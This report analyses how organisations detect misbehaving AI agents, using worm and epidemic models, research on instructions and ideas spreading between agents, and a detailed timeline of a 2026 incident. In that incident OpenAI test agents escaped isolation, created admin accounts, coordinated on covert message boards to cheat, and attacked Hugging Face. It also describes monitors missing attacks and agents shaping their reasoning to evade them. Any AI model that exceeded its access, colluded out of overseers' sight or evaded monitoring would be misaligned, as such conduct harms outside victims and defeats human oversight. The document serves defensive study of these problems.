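Some organisations look for cases themselves instead of waiting for reports. *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* gives a similar formula for a programme that tests a fixed number of samples at regular intervals. Doubling the number of samples or the test's sensitivity halves the expected share of the population affected at first detection. That share grows exponentially with the length of any lag before new cases become detectable. Suppose a developer reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts a day and recognises 60% of the bad ones, but misbehaviour becomes visible only a day after an agent is affected. By this formula, an incident that doubles every six hours would affect about 7% of sessions at first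 detection, compared with 0.2% for one that doubles daily.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

The figure of 1,600 is an average, and the actual size varies widely by chance. With a reporting probability of 1%, about one incident in ten produces a report within its first ten cases, and one in twenty passes 300 cases before the first report. After the 24-hour delay, the first group would have 160 cases or fewer and the second more than 4,800. Because of this variation, *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* estimates a range of probable sizes for the first detected cluster of the Alpha coronavirus variant, which was found through a British sample from September 2020.

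The formula also assumes that there are always new victims to reach. In a real incident, growth slows as potential victims run out, which is called saturation. If only 1,000 agents have the relevant weakness, there can't be 1,600 cases, and many attempts to spread will hit already affected agents well before the count reaches 1,000.

When reports are clustered, cases don't all have the same chance of being reported. An average reporting rate of 1% may mean that one company in ten reports a tenth of its cases and the rest report nothing. An incident that starts at a company that reports nothing can grow far beyond 100 cases before it reaches one that reports. Several reports then arrive together and make an old incident look new. Identical agents create a similar problem, because a monitor that misses one tends to miss the others.

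People who misuse AI can launch many attacks at once. If a fraud ring prepares 5,000 calls for one weekend, the size of the incident when it is recognized depends on how many calls the ring has placed by then, not on growth from a single case. Doubling times don't help estimate that size until other groups copy the method.

### What computer worms showed

Computer worms are useful test cases because researchers have measured their growth, partly by watching traffic sent to unused internet addresses. On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and claffy's *Code-Red*. The number of infected computers grew exponentially from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC, doubling every 37 minutes. The infection rate peaked at about 2,000 new machines a minute, then fell.

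An earlier version had circulated for a week and spread slowly, because every copy tried the same list of addresses. The version of 19 July was almost identical, but each copy tried a different list. A defender who had measured growth during that first week would have badly underestimated how fast the second version would spread.

After SQL Slammer was released on 25 January 2003, the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*). The worm reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues counted nearly 75,000 infected machines, which they consider an undercount (2003, *Inside the Slammer Worm*). Slammer fitted into a single packet of data and, unlike the earlier worm Code Red, did not have to wait for a reply from each machine it tried. After about three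 minutes, it was using so much network capacity that its own growth slowed.

Many sites were blocking Slammer's easily recognised traffic within an hour, which is quick by ordinary standards, but almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. An hour is more than 400 times Slammer's initial doubling time, so the formula gives an impossibly large number of infections. The correct estimate is the total number of vulnerable machines.

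In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated worms like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable machines to find how quickly a defence must react. They counted a worm as contained if, with 95% certainty, it infected no more than 1% of those machines in 24 hours. Blocking infected machines one by one worked only if the system reacted within 20 minutes of each infection. A filter that recognised the worm's content could take up to two hours, because one sample was enough to block every copy.

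Faster worms left much less time to react. To keep a worm that searched ten times as fast as Code Red below 10% of machines, the system had to react within three minutes if it blocked machines, or within 18 minutes if it filtered content. At a hundred times Code Red's speed, the limit for content filtering fell to two minutes. These figures assume that every network takes part. Filters at only the 100 largest internet providers covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but the worm with ten times Code Red's speed still reached at least 18% of machines, even when the system reacted in less than a second. The researchers concluded that containment must be automatic, act within minutes and cover nearly all paths.

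The comparison suggests an AI company should not rely on suspending accounts or agents one at a time. A classifier that recognises the harmful instructions could block every copy of them at once. But agents often reword what they pass on, and *AgentWorm* (2026) notes that this defeats filters that look for exact text. Rewording also garbles the instructions, which limits how far they spread.

### Experiments on spread among AI agents

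Whether a behaviour keeps spreading among agents depends on how many others each affected agent reaches and how likely each one is to adopt it. The behaviour can grow exponentially if the product of these two numbers is greater than one, and otherwise it tends to die out.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models adopt unsafe work from another agent. They gave four models 20 scenarios in which an agent could carry out a prohibited action. The models did so in 0–5% of scenarios on ordinary tasks, but in 40–95% when they inherited another agent's unsafe work and were told to continue. At 40%, the number of agents doing unsafe work would grow if each handed its work to three others. However, the researchers constructed the unsafe work themselves and ran each scenario only once per condition. They also did not test whether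 recipients passed the work on, so the results don't show a chain reaction.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tracked ideas as they spread from one AI agent to the next. They used an automated search to develop ideas that agents would pass on, some harmless and some destructive. In one test, an agent carrying such an idea joined a coding team of six. In another, agents met in pairs and exchanged messages, then kept only what they had saved in files. The researchers followed some ideas for ten steps. In the tests with instructions to perform a specific action, the first agent infected its partner in 61% of meetings, and most later carriers did so in 55%. At 55%, the idea reaches a growing number of agents if each carrier meets just two others.

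Those rates apply to ideas that the researchers had developed through a search for ideas that spread, and to agents with no other task. Agents with coding tasks often forgot to pass the idea on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused from the start, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. The same search failed to produce an idea that spread through posts on a replica of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the researchers found no idea that had spread very successfully on the real site. The risk was real but limited for the models they tested.

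Slower channels can still reach most of a population. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulated groups of personal assistants that never communicated directly. Their users exchanged reports and other files, and one file contained instructions that the assistants tended to remember and copy into new files. Across 36 groups of three to 12 assistants, the attacker's goal reached 38% of assistants with the most resistant of four models and 98% with the least resistant. In runs with 30 assistants and three contaminated files, it reached 60–100%.

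Growth in the larger runs was roughly linear, at about one new assistant every two time steps, although each assistant affected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others. Assistants usually adopted the goal when they read a contaminated file, but most of the files they read were clean. With linear growth, a delay of 24 steps would add about 12 cases, far fewer than the exponential formula predicts. This can't be assumed to hold in a large company, because going from three assistants to 30 takes only 3.3 doublings, so these groups were too small to show sustained exponential growth even if the conditions for it existed.

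The spread was also uneven. Just over half of the affected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. An incident like this can fade out several times and then grow quickly once it reaches a widely read assistant. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) also found that an agent's influence depends on its position. A bias planted in the central agent of a small network changed about 27% of the surrounding agents' decisions, but planting it in one to three of the four outer agents had almost no effect on the centre. In densely connected networks, one to three biased agents also had little influence.

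Agents may not adopt a belief at a constant rate either. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), the likelihood of adoption stayed low at first and then rose steeply, as it does for people who join in only once several acquaintances have. Early growth would then look harmless, and a doubling time estimated from it would be too long. Late detection would also make the incident harder to reverse, because established beliefs in the study were harder to remove than to prevent.

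None of these experiments gives a doubling time in hours that a company could put into the formula, because the researchers decided how often the agents met. If each affected agent affects two others, the number of new cases doubles with every round of contact, but a round might take minutes among agents that message each other constantly or a week among assistants whose users swap reports. Doubling times are also hard to estimate from real incidents. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board in the Hugging Face incident, but Anderson notes that the agents that found it were probably already looking for ways to cheat. That makes the count a poor guide to how easily an ordinary agent would have joined.

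The reporting probability may also be lower than it looks, because an agent can spread instructions without doing visible harm. In the *AgentWorm* experiments, the attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Blocking the harmful command did not always stop an agent from storing the instructions and passing them on, so a monitor that checks only for harmful commands would miss such an agent. Isolating the agents so that they could not change their permanent files reduced complete infections to zero in the tests.

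Contaminated files cause a similar problem after detection. In one of the 30-assistant runs, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end such an incident, because it can pick up the same instructions from the next file it reads.

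## Which alerts fired in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents shared an internal Artifactory server, which supplied them with software packages, and they discovered they could leave each other notes on it. Many of them had impossible tasks, so they used the notes to look for ways to cheat together. They attacked Hugging Face because they thought it held material that would help.

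OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists the company's alerts and what its staff did about them, with some times given to the minute. The outside investigators OpenAI invited did not check that list, because the company's detection and response were outside the scope of their investigation. All times below are in UTC.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and unauthorised internet access | An internal OpenAI team | OpenAI reports no action |
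| 27 June | A port sweep inside OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the test run |
| 5 July | A server outage, then signs of an intruder with administrator rights | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Took the server offline, replaced it and blocked the flaw |
| 7 July | No new alert | OpenAI | Restarted its cybersecurity tests |
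| 11–13 July | Warnings from several security tools | Hugging Face | Did not escalate them at first, then cut the agents off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an attack by AI agents | OpenAI, among others | Asked the next day whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | A monitoring tool, then incident responders | Began stopping ExploitGym that evening |
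| 20 July | The same stolen credentials in both companies' evidence | Both companies | OpenAI told Hugging Face of the link and blocked the test entirely |

### What OpenAI did with each alert

The agents had been leaving notes on the server since 12 May, when one of them asked for a missing file. On 26 May they first used the server to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed an agent on the message board and some of the unauthorised internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to this early observation when OpenAI published its report in August.

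On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones answer. The alert was timely, as agents had gained administrator rights on the server only the evening before. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. On-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the server stayed online for another eight days.

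OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. A likely reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack systems, so a port sweep looks like ordinary work. The sweep should have looked less ordinary once the responders knew that the agents were probing the company's own network and cooperating with each other.

On 4 July the agents overloaded the server until it stopped working. This triggered an outage alert, but during the repair, responders found unauthorised plug-ins and an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the server offline on 5 July and replaced it. They removed the login that all the agents had shared and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

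These repairs fixed the server but did nothing about the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although an internal team had seen it in May and the on-call responders in June. OpenAI had also trained the main model in the new tests while the old board was in use. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. OpenAI lists no alert of its own for the next 11 days.

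On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system, apparently built on tools for security research, had broken into its production machines. OpenAI was still running a hacking test with AI agents. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Searching its own agents' transcripts for mentions of Hugging Face might have shown whether those agents were involved. OpenAI later ran such a search to collect transcripts for the outside investigators.

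The alert that finally led to a response came at 12:03 on 19 July and had no direct connection with Hugging Face. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems that day. Some of these agents ran on a different model, and OpenAI considers their activity separate from the earlier break-in. If they had done nothing conspicuous, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what had happened.

Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.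 Each company had part of the evidence, and they connected it as soon as they compared specific credentials and server names.

### How the delays compare with the speed of the attack

The port-sweep alert and the alert of 19 July were 22 days apart. OpenAI dates the relevant activity from 8 July, which puts the 19 July alert 11 days after the start. Other starting points are just as defensible. The delay is 54 days if counted from the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May, and 68 days if counted from the first note on the message board. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, nine days after they first extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's machines.

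The agents first ran their own command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from controlling that one machine to having administrative access in several clusters (groups of machines that a company manages together). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own reconstruction, places the decisive step at 22:43, about six and a half hours after the first command, when a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights across several clusters. An employee had set up the account behind that credential with far too many permissions.

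Even an instant alert would have left OpenAI little time to stop the agents. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the first runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents took full control of a machine in the research network and read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool. If OpenAI had received an alert at 16:07 on 11 July and taken as long to respond, it would have started stopping agents about an hour before they obtained the administrator credential at Hugging Face.

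Complete containment took longer. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything using the main model's family, but it then found another copy still running and stopped it on 29 July.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face recognised the attack about a week before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's security software records far more odd events than people could read. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model first separates the events that look real from the daily noise. Hugging Face found the intrusion by looking for connections among the remaining events. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, explains on the website of the security training organisation SANS that single alerts were not enough because each of the agents' early probes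 looked too minor to reach the threshold for escalation.

The notice appeared on Thursday 16 July and dated the detection to "earlier this week", probably Monday the 13th. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 that day, after the security team had cut their network access. By then the agents had been able to run commands on Hugging Face's machines for about 46 hours, mostly over a weekend.

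Hugging Face could have recognised the attack sooner with the signals it had. noze reports that several layers of Hugging Face's security software produced warnings during the attack, but that their priority stayed too low and they were not combined in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came at weekends, although its staff acted on both July alerts the same day.

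To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's security team needed its own logs and those from a machine outside the company that the agents had used as a base. The team recovered some of the outside logs while fighting off the intrusion. According to the team's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it turned the recovered logs into a list of commands and matched these with Hugging Face's own records from the affected machines. The agents had split up and encrypted much of their traffic, so the team used a language model to decode most of it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that decoding revealed.

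Hugging Face's analysis produced a list of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups, running from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, also by Hugging Face, shows them in an animated replay. Using language models, the team finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected. It first tried commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands, so the models' safety filters blocked them. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

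The number of actions is a poor measure of harm. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the effect. noze's daily figures place 4,914 of the actions on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had broken into Hugging Face's production machines. Daily volume would also have been a misleading warning sign, because it fell by 70% from 9 to 10 July, then rose almost sevenfold on the day of the break-in. Total patient numbers in Paris in 2003 were just as uninformative.

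Hugging Face also rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies as a precaution, because responders doubted the records. Lee writes that the agents had left test code all over the system, and that responders could not tell it from real tools for hiding an intruder.

Hugging Face published its notice before it knew whether the attacker had reached customers' data or which model was behind the attack. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this was the right level of certainty for a first notice. The full reconstruction followed 11 days later and narrowed the affected customer content to five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Waiting for that result would have delayed the notice, including its advice that customers replace their access tokens, until 27 July.

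### What the outside investigators counted

In its reconstruction, Hugging Face refers to the attacker as "the agent", in the singular. A victim may be unable to tell from the actions it sees whether one agent or hundreds performed them. The count of agents comes from three researchers to whom OpenAI gave access, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent each other over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

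The attack qualifies as a fast incident because it went from a minor project to the board's main activity between the morning and afternoon of 11 July. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved early that day, when an agent confirmed that it could read files from Hugging Face's machines. The share then rose to over 90%. The board's membership grew partly because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

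At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these agents' runs, but they could not identify it. The attack was therefore already declining when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day, so judging the defence by the speed of the decline would overstate its effect.

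The messages were hard to count. The agents wrote their notes as folder names, and the investigators received 1.2 million entries from the board. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Counting every entry would have overstated the number of messages and files about 17-fold.

The data also had gaps. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received a broader set of 1,196, which OpenAI had found by searching for traces of the message board, so any agent that never used the board would be missing. To check coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts they came from. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the board's traffic. But most of the transcripts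 were missing some activity, so they contained only a little over 90% of what agents did on the board.

OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the server, but agents also exchanged some files through outside services. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The figure of 1,200 is therefore probably a slight undercount. The figure of 700 could be too high or too low, because it depends on judgements about which agents took part, and the investigators left much of that kind of work to AI.

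Wijk and colleagues had little choice but to use an AI model to read the transcripts, since no human could have read them in six days. But they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. The counts are more trustworthy than the descriptions of motives, because the investigators could trace individual messages to their authors.

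For studying detection, the most serious limitation of the transcripts is that nearly all of them date from 7 to 13 July. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the server was replaced and none from the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The transcripts therefore can't help establish what the on-call staff could have seen on 27 June.

### Missing sensors or failed triage?

OpenAI was slow to recognise the incident, apparently for two reasons. In the weeks before the restart on 7 July, its sensors seem to have worked, but its staff seem not to have acted on what the sensors detected. After the restart, OpenAI seems to have lacked the sensors to see what its agents were doing.

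After the restart, agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages on OpenAI's own server and attacked another company for three days. OpenAI has not reported that any of this set off an alert. The agents reasoned openly about what they had found, and one wrote, "There is a shared message board". OpenAI had software that checked agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had used it mainly on internal coding work and much less on research tests. OpenAI now runs such monitoring far more widely, and believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

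That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it already knowing the details of the incident, and did not say how many false alarms the same system would raise. An alert also has to lead to a decision. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 27 June, investigated it competently and let the test continue.

The argument that triage failed rests on what OpenAI knew before 7 July. People at the company had seen the message board twice, and by 5 July they had proof that agents had taken over a server. Nobody with authority over the restart seems to have put these facts together. If they had, they would have known to watch for messages between agents when the tests resumed. OpenAI therefore lacked a suitable sensor in July partly because of poor escalation in May and June.

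The on-call staff can easily be judged too harshly. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff investigated and rightly closed in those weeks, so outsiders cannot calculate the positive predictive value of a port-sweep alert during a hacking test. If 200 such alerts had been false alarms, letting the test run would have been a reasonable decision based on the alert alone. Letting it run after the responders had discovered the message board is harder to defend, and a restart two days after they had found intruders with administrator rights is harder still.

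Stopping the test on 27 June would probably not have been enough to prevent the attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran in later tests and got out through a different flaw in the server. A longer pause might have prevented it if OpenAI had used the time to find out why its agents were cooperating.

OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. It writes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it is reviewing how it handles such incidents. It also stresses that the events were unusual and that misbehaviour by agents did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. This plausibly explains the failure in May and June. A security team looks for intruders and an alignment team studies how models behave, so agents that pass notes on a package server can easily fall outside both teams' responsibilities.

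Critics objected to the delay even before OpenAI published its dates. IANS's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026) reported on 29 July that OpenAI had allegedly taken a week to establish that its agent was responsible. Reuters had also reported a delay of several days. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI replied that the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. OpenAI's own dates have since confirmed the delay. The intrusion ended on 13 July, and the company connected it to its agent on 20 July.

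Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, goes further and calls the incident an operational security failure. Horatau argues that engineers have known for 30 years to assume that a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) will fail, yet OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a shared server with network access. The alerts largely support this view, because catching the port sweep and the outage took only ordinary security tools and no special knowledge of AI. The view fits the message board less well, because standard security practice offers little guidance on what to do when hundreds of test agents start organising themselves.

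Schneier asks why US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. Prosecutors would have trouble proving intent, since OpenAI did not set out to attack anyone. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July would be important evidence in such a case because they show how much OpenAI's staff knew before the agents reached Hugging Face.

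## Warning signals inside the organisations that run AI agents

An organisation that runs AI agents can review the agents' actions and written reasoning, monitor its network and accounts, and listen to its staff. How much warning a signal gives depends on what it measures and when a person or program checks it.

### Before the action, minutes later or months later

The best time to check an action is before it takes effect. Anthropic's classifier for attempted escapes does this, and OpenAI's coding product Codex has a similar check called auto-review. When an agent requests elevated permissions, a second model reads the request and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI later ran auto-review on some of the sessions from the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. Auto-review was not running in July because OpenAI was measuring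 hacking ability without the safeguards it gives customers.

These checks slow down every agent, including those that do nothing wrong. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each check takes half a second. The agent loses about 17 minutes a day, which most companies could accept. But if the check also stops one harmless action in a thousand, each agent waits for a human twice a day, and 500 agents produce 1,000 interruptions. People who get that many requests are likely to approve them without reading them. The company can reduce the number by checking only the riskiest actions, as auto-review does, but then everything else goes unchecked.

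Checking an agent's actions some minutes later does not slow the agent down, and the reviewer can look at several steps together. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI now expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

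The duty to pause is probably the more important change. On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, and it seems they did not have to justify that choice. Now doubt alone is a reason to stop. False alarms will sometimes halt useful work, so the rule is tolerable only if severe alerts are fairly rare.

Together, the two limits allow an hour between a flag and a pause. In that time, an incident that doubles every six hours grows by about 12%, while one that doubles every ten minutes grows 64-fold. The hour starts only when a monitor flags something, and OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents waited for the session to end, which can take a long time. According to Anthropic, the runs in which its models attacked real systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

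Searching stored transcripts in a batch after the agents have run is the slowest check, but it can cover nearly everything, and investigators can look for things nobody had thought of at the time. Anthropic did this twice in the summer of 2026. It first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three attacks on real systems. To publish quickly, it had relied on AI agents for the search, and they missed a group of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth attack among them.

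It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four attacks and nothing else as serious. As with the French death counts of 2003, a fast count with poor coverage was worth publishing, and a slower one corrected it. But a search of past transcripts cannot stop an attack, and the fourth one, from January, was already about seven months old.

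### Reviewing actions and reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and a monitor can read it alongside the commands they run. The reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, which a log of actions can't. Monitoring it also produces false alarms, because an agent that considers a forbidden shortcut and rejects it may write much the same words as one that takes it.

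In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents that had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, as well as cases that would probably have gone unnoticed. Matching the employees' reports is a weak test, because employees read only a tiny part of what agents write. OpenAI also reported a perfect score for its latest monitor on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic.

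OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's system as of October, which has four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal numerical activity instead of its words. The next three are, in order, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. In August, SecurityWeek reported that the first layer inspects this activity at every token the model produces. Automated investigators then search the reasoning and tool use for data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards.

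The layers reduce the amount of computing needed, although SecurityWeek still describes it as substantial. Suppose a company runs ten million sessions and each of four layers passes on 5% of what it receives. The last layer, which uses the most computing per session, examines 1,250 sessions, and about 60 reach a person. But misses accumulate across the layers. If every layer passes on 90% of the real cases it receives, only 66% reach a person (0.9⁴), so a company that reports the sensitivity of a single layer overstates the sensitivity of the whole system.

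| Check | When it happens | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier for escapes | Before the action | Attempts to escape a test environment, and unexpected internet access |
| OpenAI's auto-review | Before the action | Actions in Codex that need elevated permissions |
| OpenAI's monitor of March 2026 | Within 30 minutes of a session's end | Internal coding agents |
| OpenAI's current system | Probes at every token; staff notified within 30 minutes of a flag, as a goal | Every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra |
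| Anthropic's search of stored transcripts | Up to seven months later | 481 million transcripts |

Reinforcement learning, in the fourth row, is training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. The table covers speed better than sensitivity because the companies have published much more about how quickly they look than about how much they miss. OpenAI does test its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it audits current traffic. In an outside test, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July. METR published their report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, in October.

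Counts of flags are hard to interpret when the model changes. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model had received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Better behaviour is a plausible explanation, and other OpenAI evaluations support it. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company also acknowledges Astra is better able to control what appears in its written reasoning, so some of the decline could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

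Anthropic has the best evidence on how different checks perform against the same incidents, because it tested its monitors on the attacks it had disclosed. Its new live monitors, which block actions before they run, caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding agent would have blocked two of the three main attacks. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst attack, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and rated the actions as doing no real harm.

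Anthropic's staff had drawn a similar conclusion from the same reasoning. In July the company described the attacks as closer to operational failures because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

Probes avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on the words. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) identifies a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by cheating, and describes probes that detect it in real time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat, so such a probe might have flagged them early, but it would also have flagged many other agents. OpenAI found that most cheating in training consists of looking up answers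 on public websites or in version histories, so an alarm for cheating in general would mostly flag cases of that kind.

### Network, identity and workload signals

Ordinary security software records connections between machines, the use of passwords and keys, and changes to permissions. It can raise an alert within seconds or minutes. It covers every program on the machines it monitors, regardless of what an agent writes about its intentions. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July were of this kind.

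These alerts are weaker when agents misuse a service they are allowed to use. The agents created the first message board without a break-in, by writing notes to the package server with a shared login that OpenAI had given them. A shared login also makes the server's records less useful to investigators, who can see what happened but not which agent did it.

Administrators, maintenance programs and agents assigned to hack cause many false alarms. But some events have almost no innocent explanation, such as an agent creating an administrator account in a sealed test. One agent did this around 26 June, and responders found the account about nine days later while dealing with an outage. On 20 July they removed 22 accounts that models had created. An alert on the first new administrator account in a test environment would take few resources and rarely raise a false alarm. OpenAI is now introducing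 a common baseline of monitoring for permissions, network traffic and cloud controls across its research systems, with extra sensors on individual machines.

Unusual use of computing time or tools can give a warning before an agent breaks any rule. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in ExploitGym, the hacking test from which the July attack began, had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

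A long run on a task that no model has solved would therefore have been a good sentinel signal. A developer could measure it while the agent was still working and use it to decide which transcripts to read first. But OpenAI worked out the pattern only afterwards, and it may not hold for other kinds of work. Because hard problems legitimately take a long time and companies train their agents to persist, the signal is better for choosing which runs to review than for deciding whether to stop one.

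### Contact between agents, and what staff notice

Any message between agents is suspicious in a test where each is supposed to work alone, but not in most other settings. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, so a monitor has to recognise contact outside that tool. The simplest such monitor would look for files that one run writes on a shared server and another run reads. It could work within minutes, but only on servers the company controls, and the July agents also kept files with an outside service.

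Such a monitor would flag some harmless behaviour. When OpenAI searched old training transcripts, it found agents leaving notes on shared systems as a kind of external memory, or to test how the system worked. Other agents sometimes found the notes, inferred that they were not alone, and began to collaborate. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A dashboard showing only the total would not have revealed this rise.

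In May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. They are the first people known to have noticed one. When responders shut down the last board on 20 July, it took up 311 repositories (storage areas) on the server.

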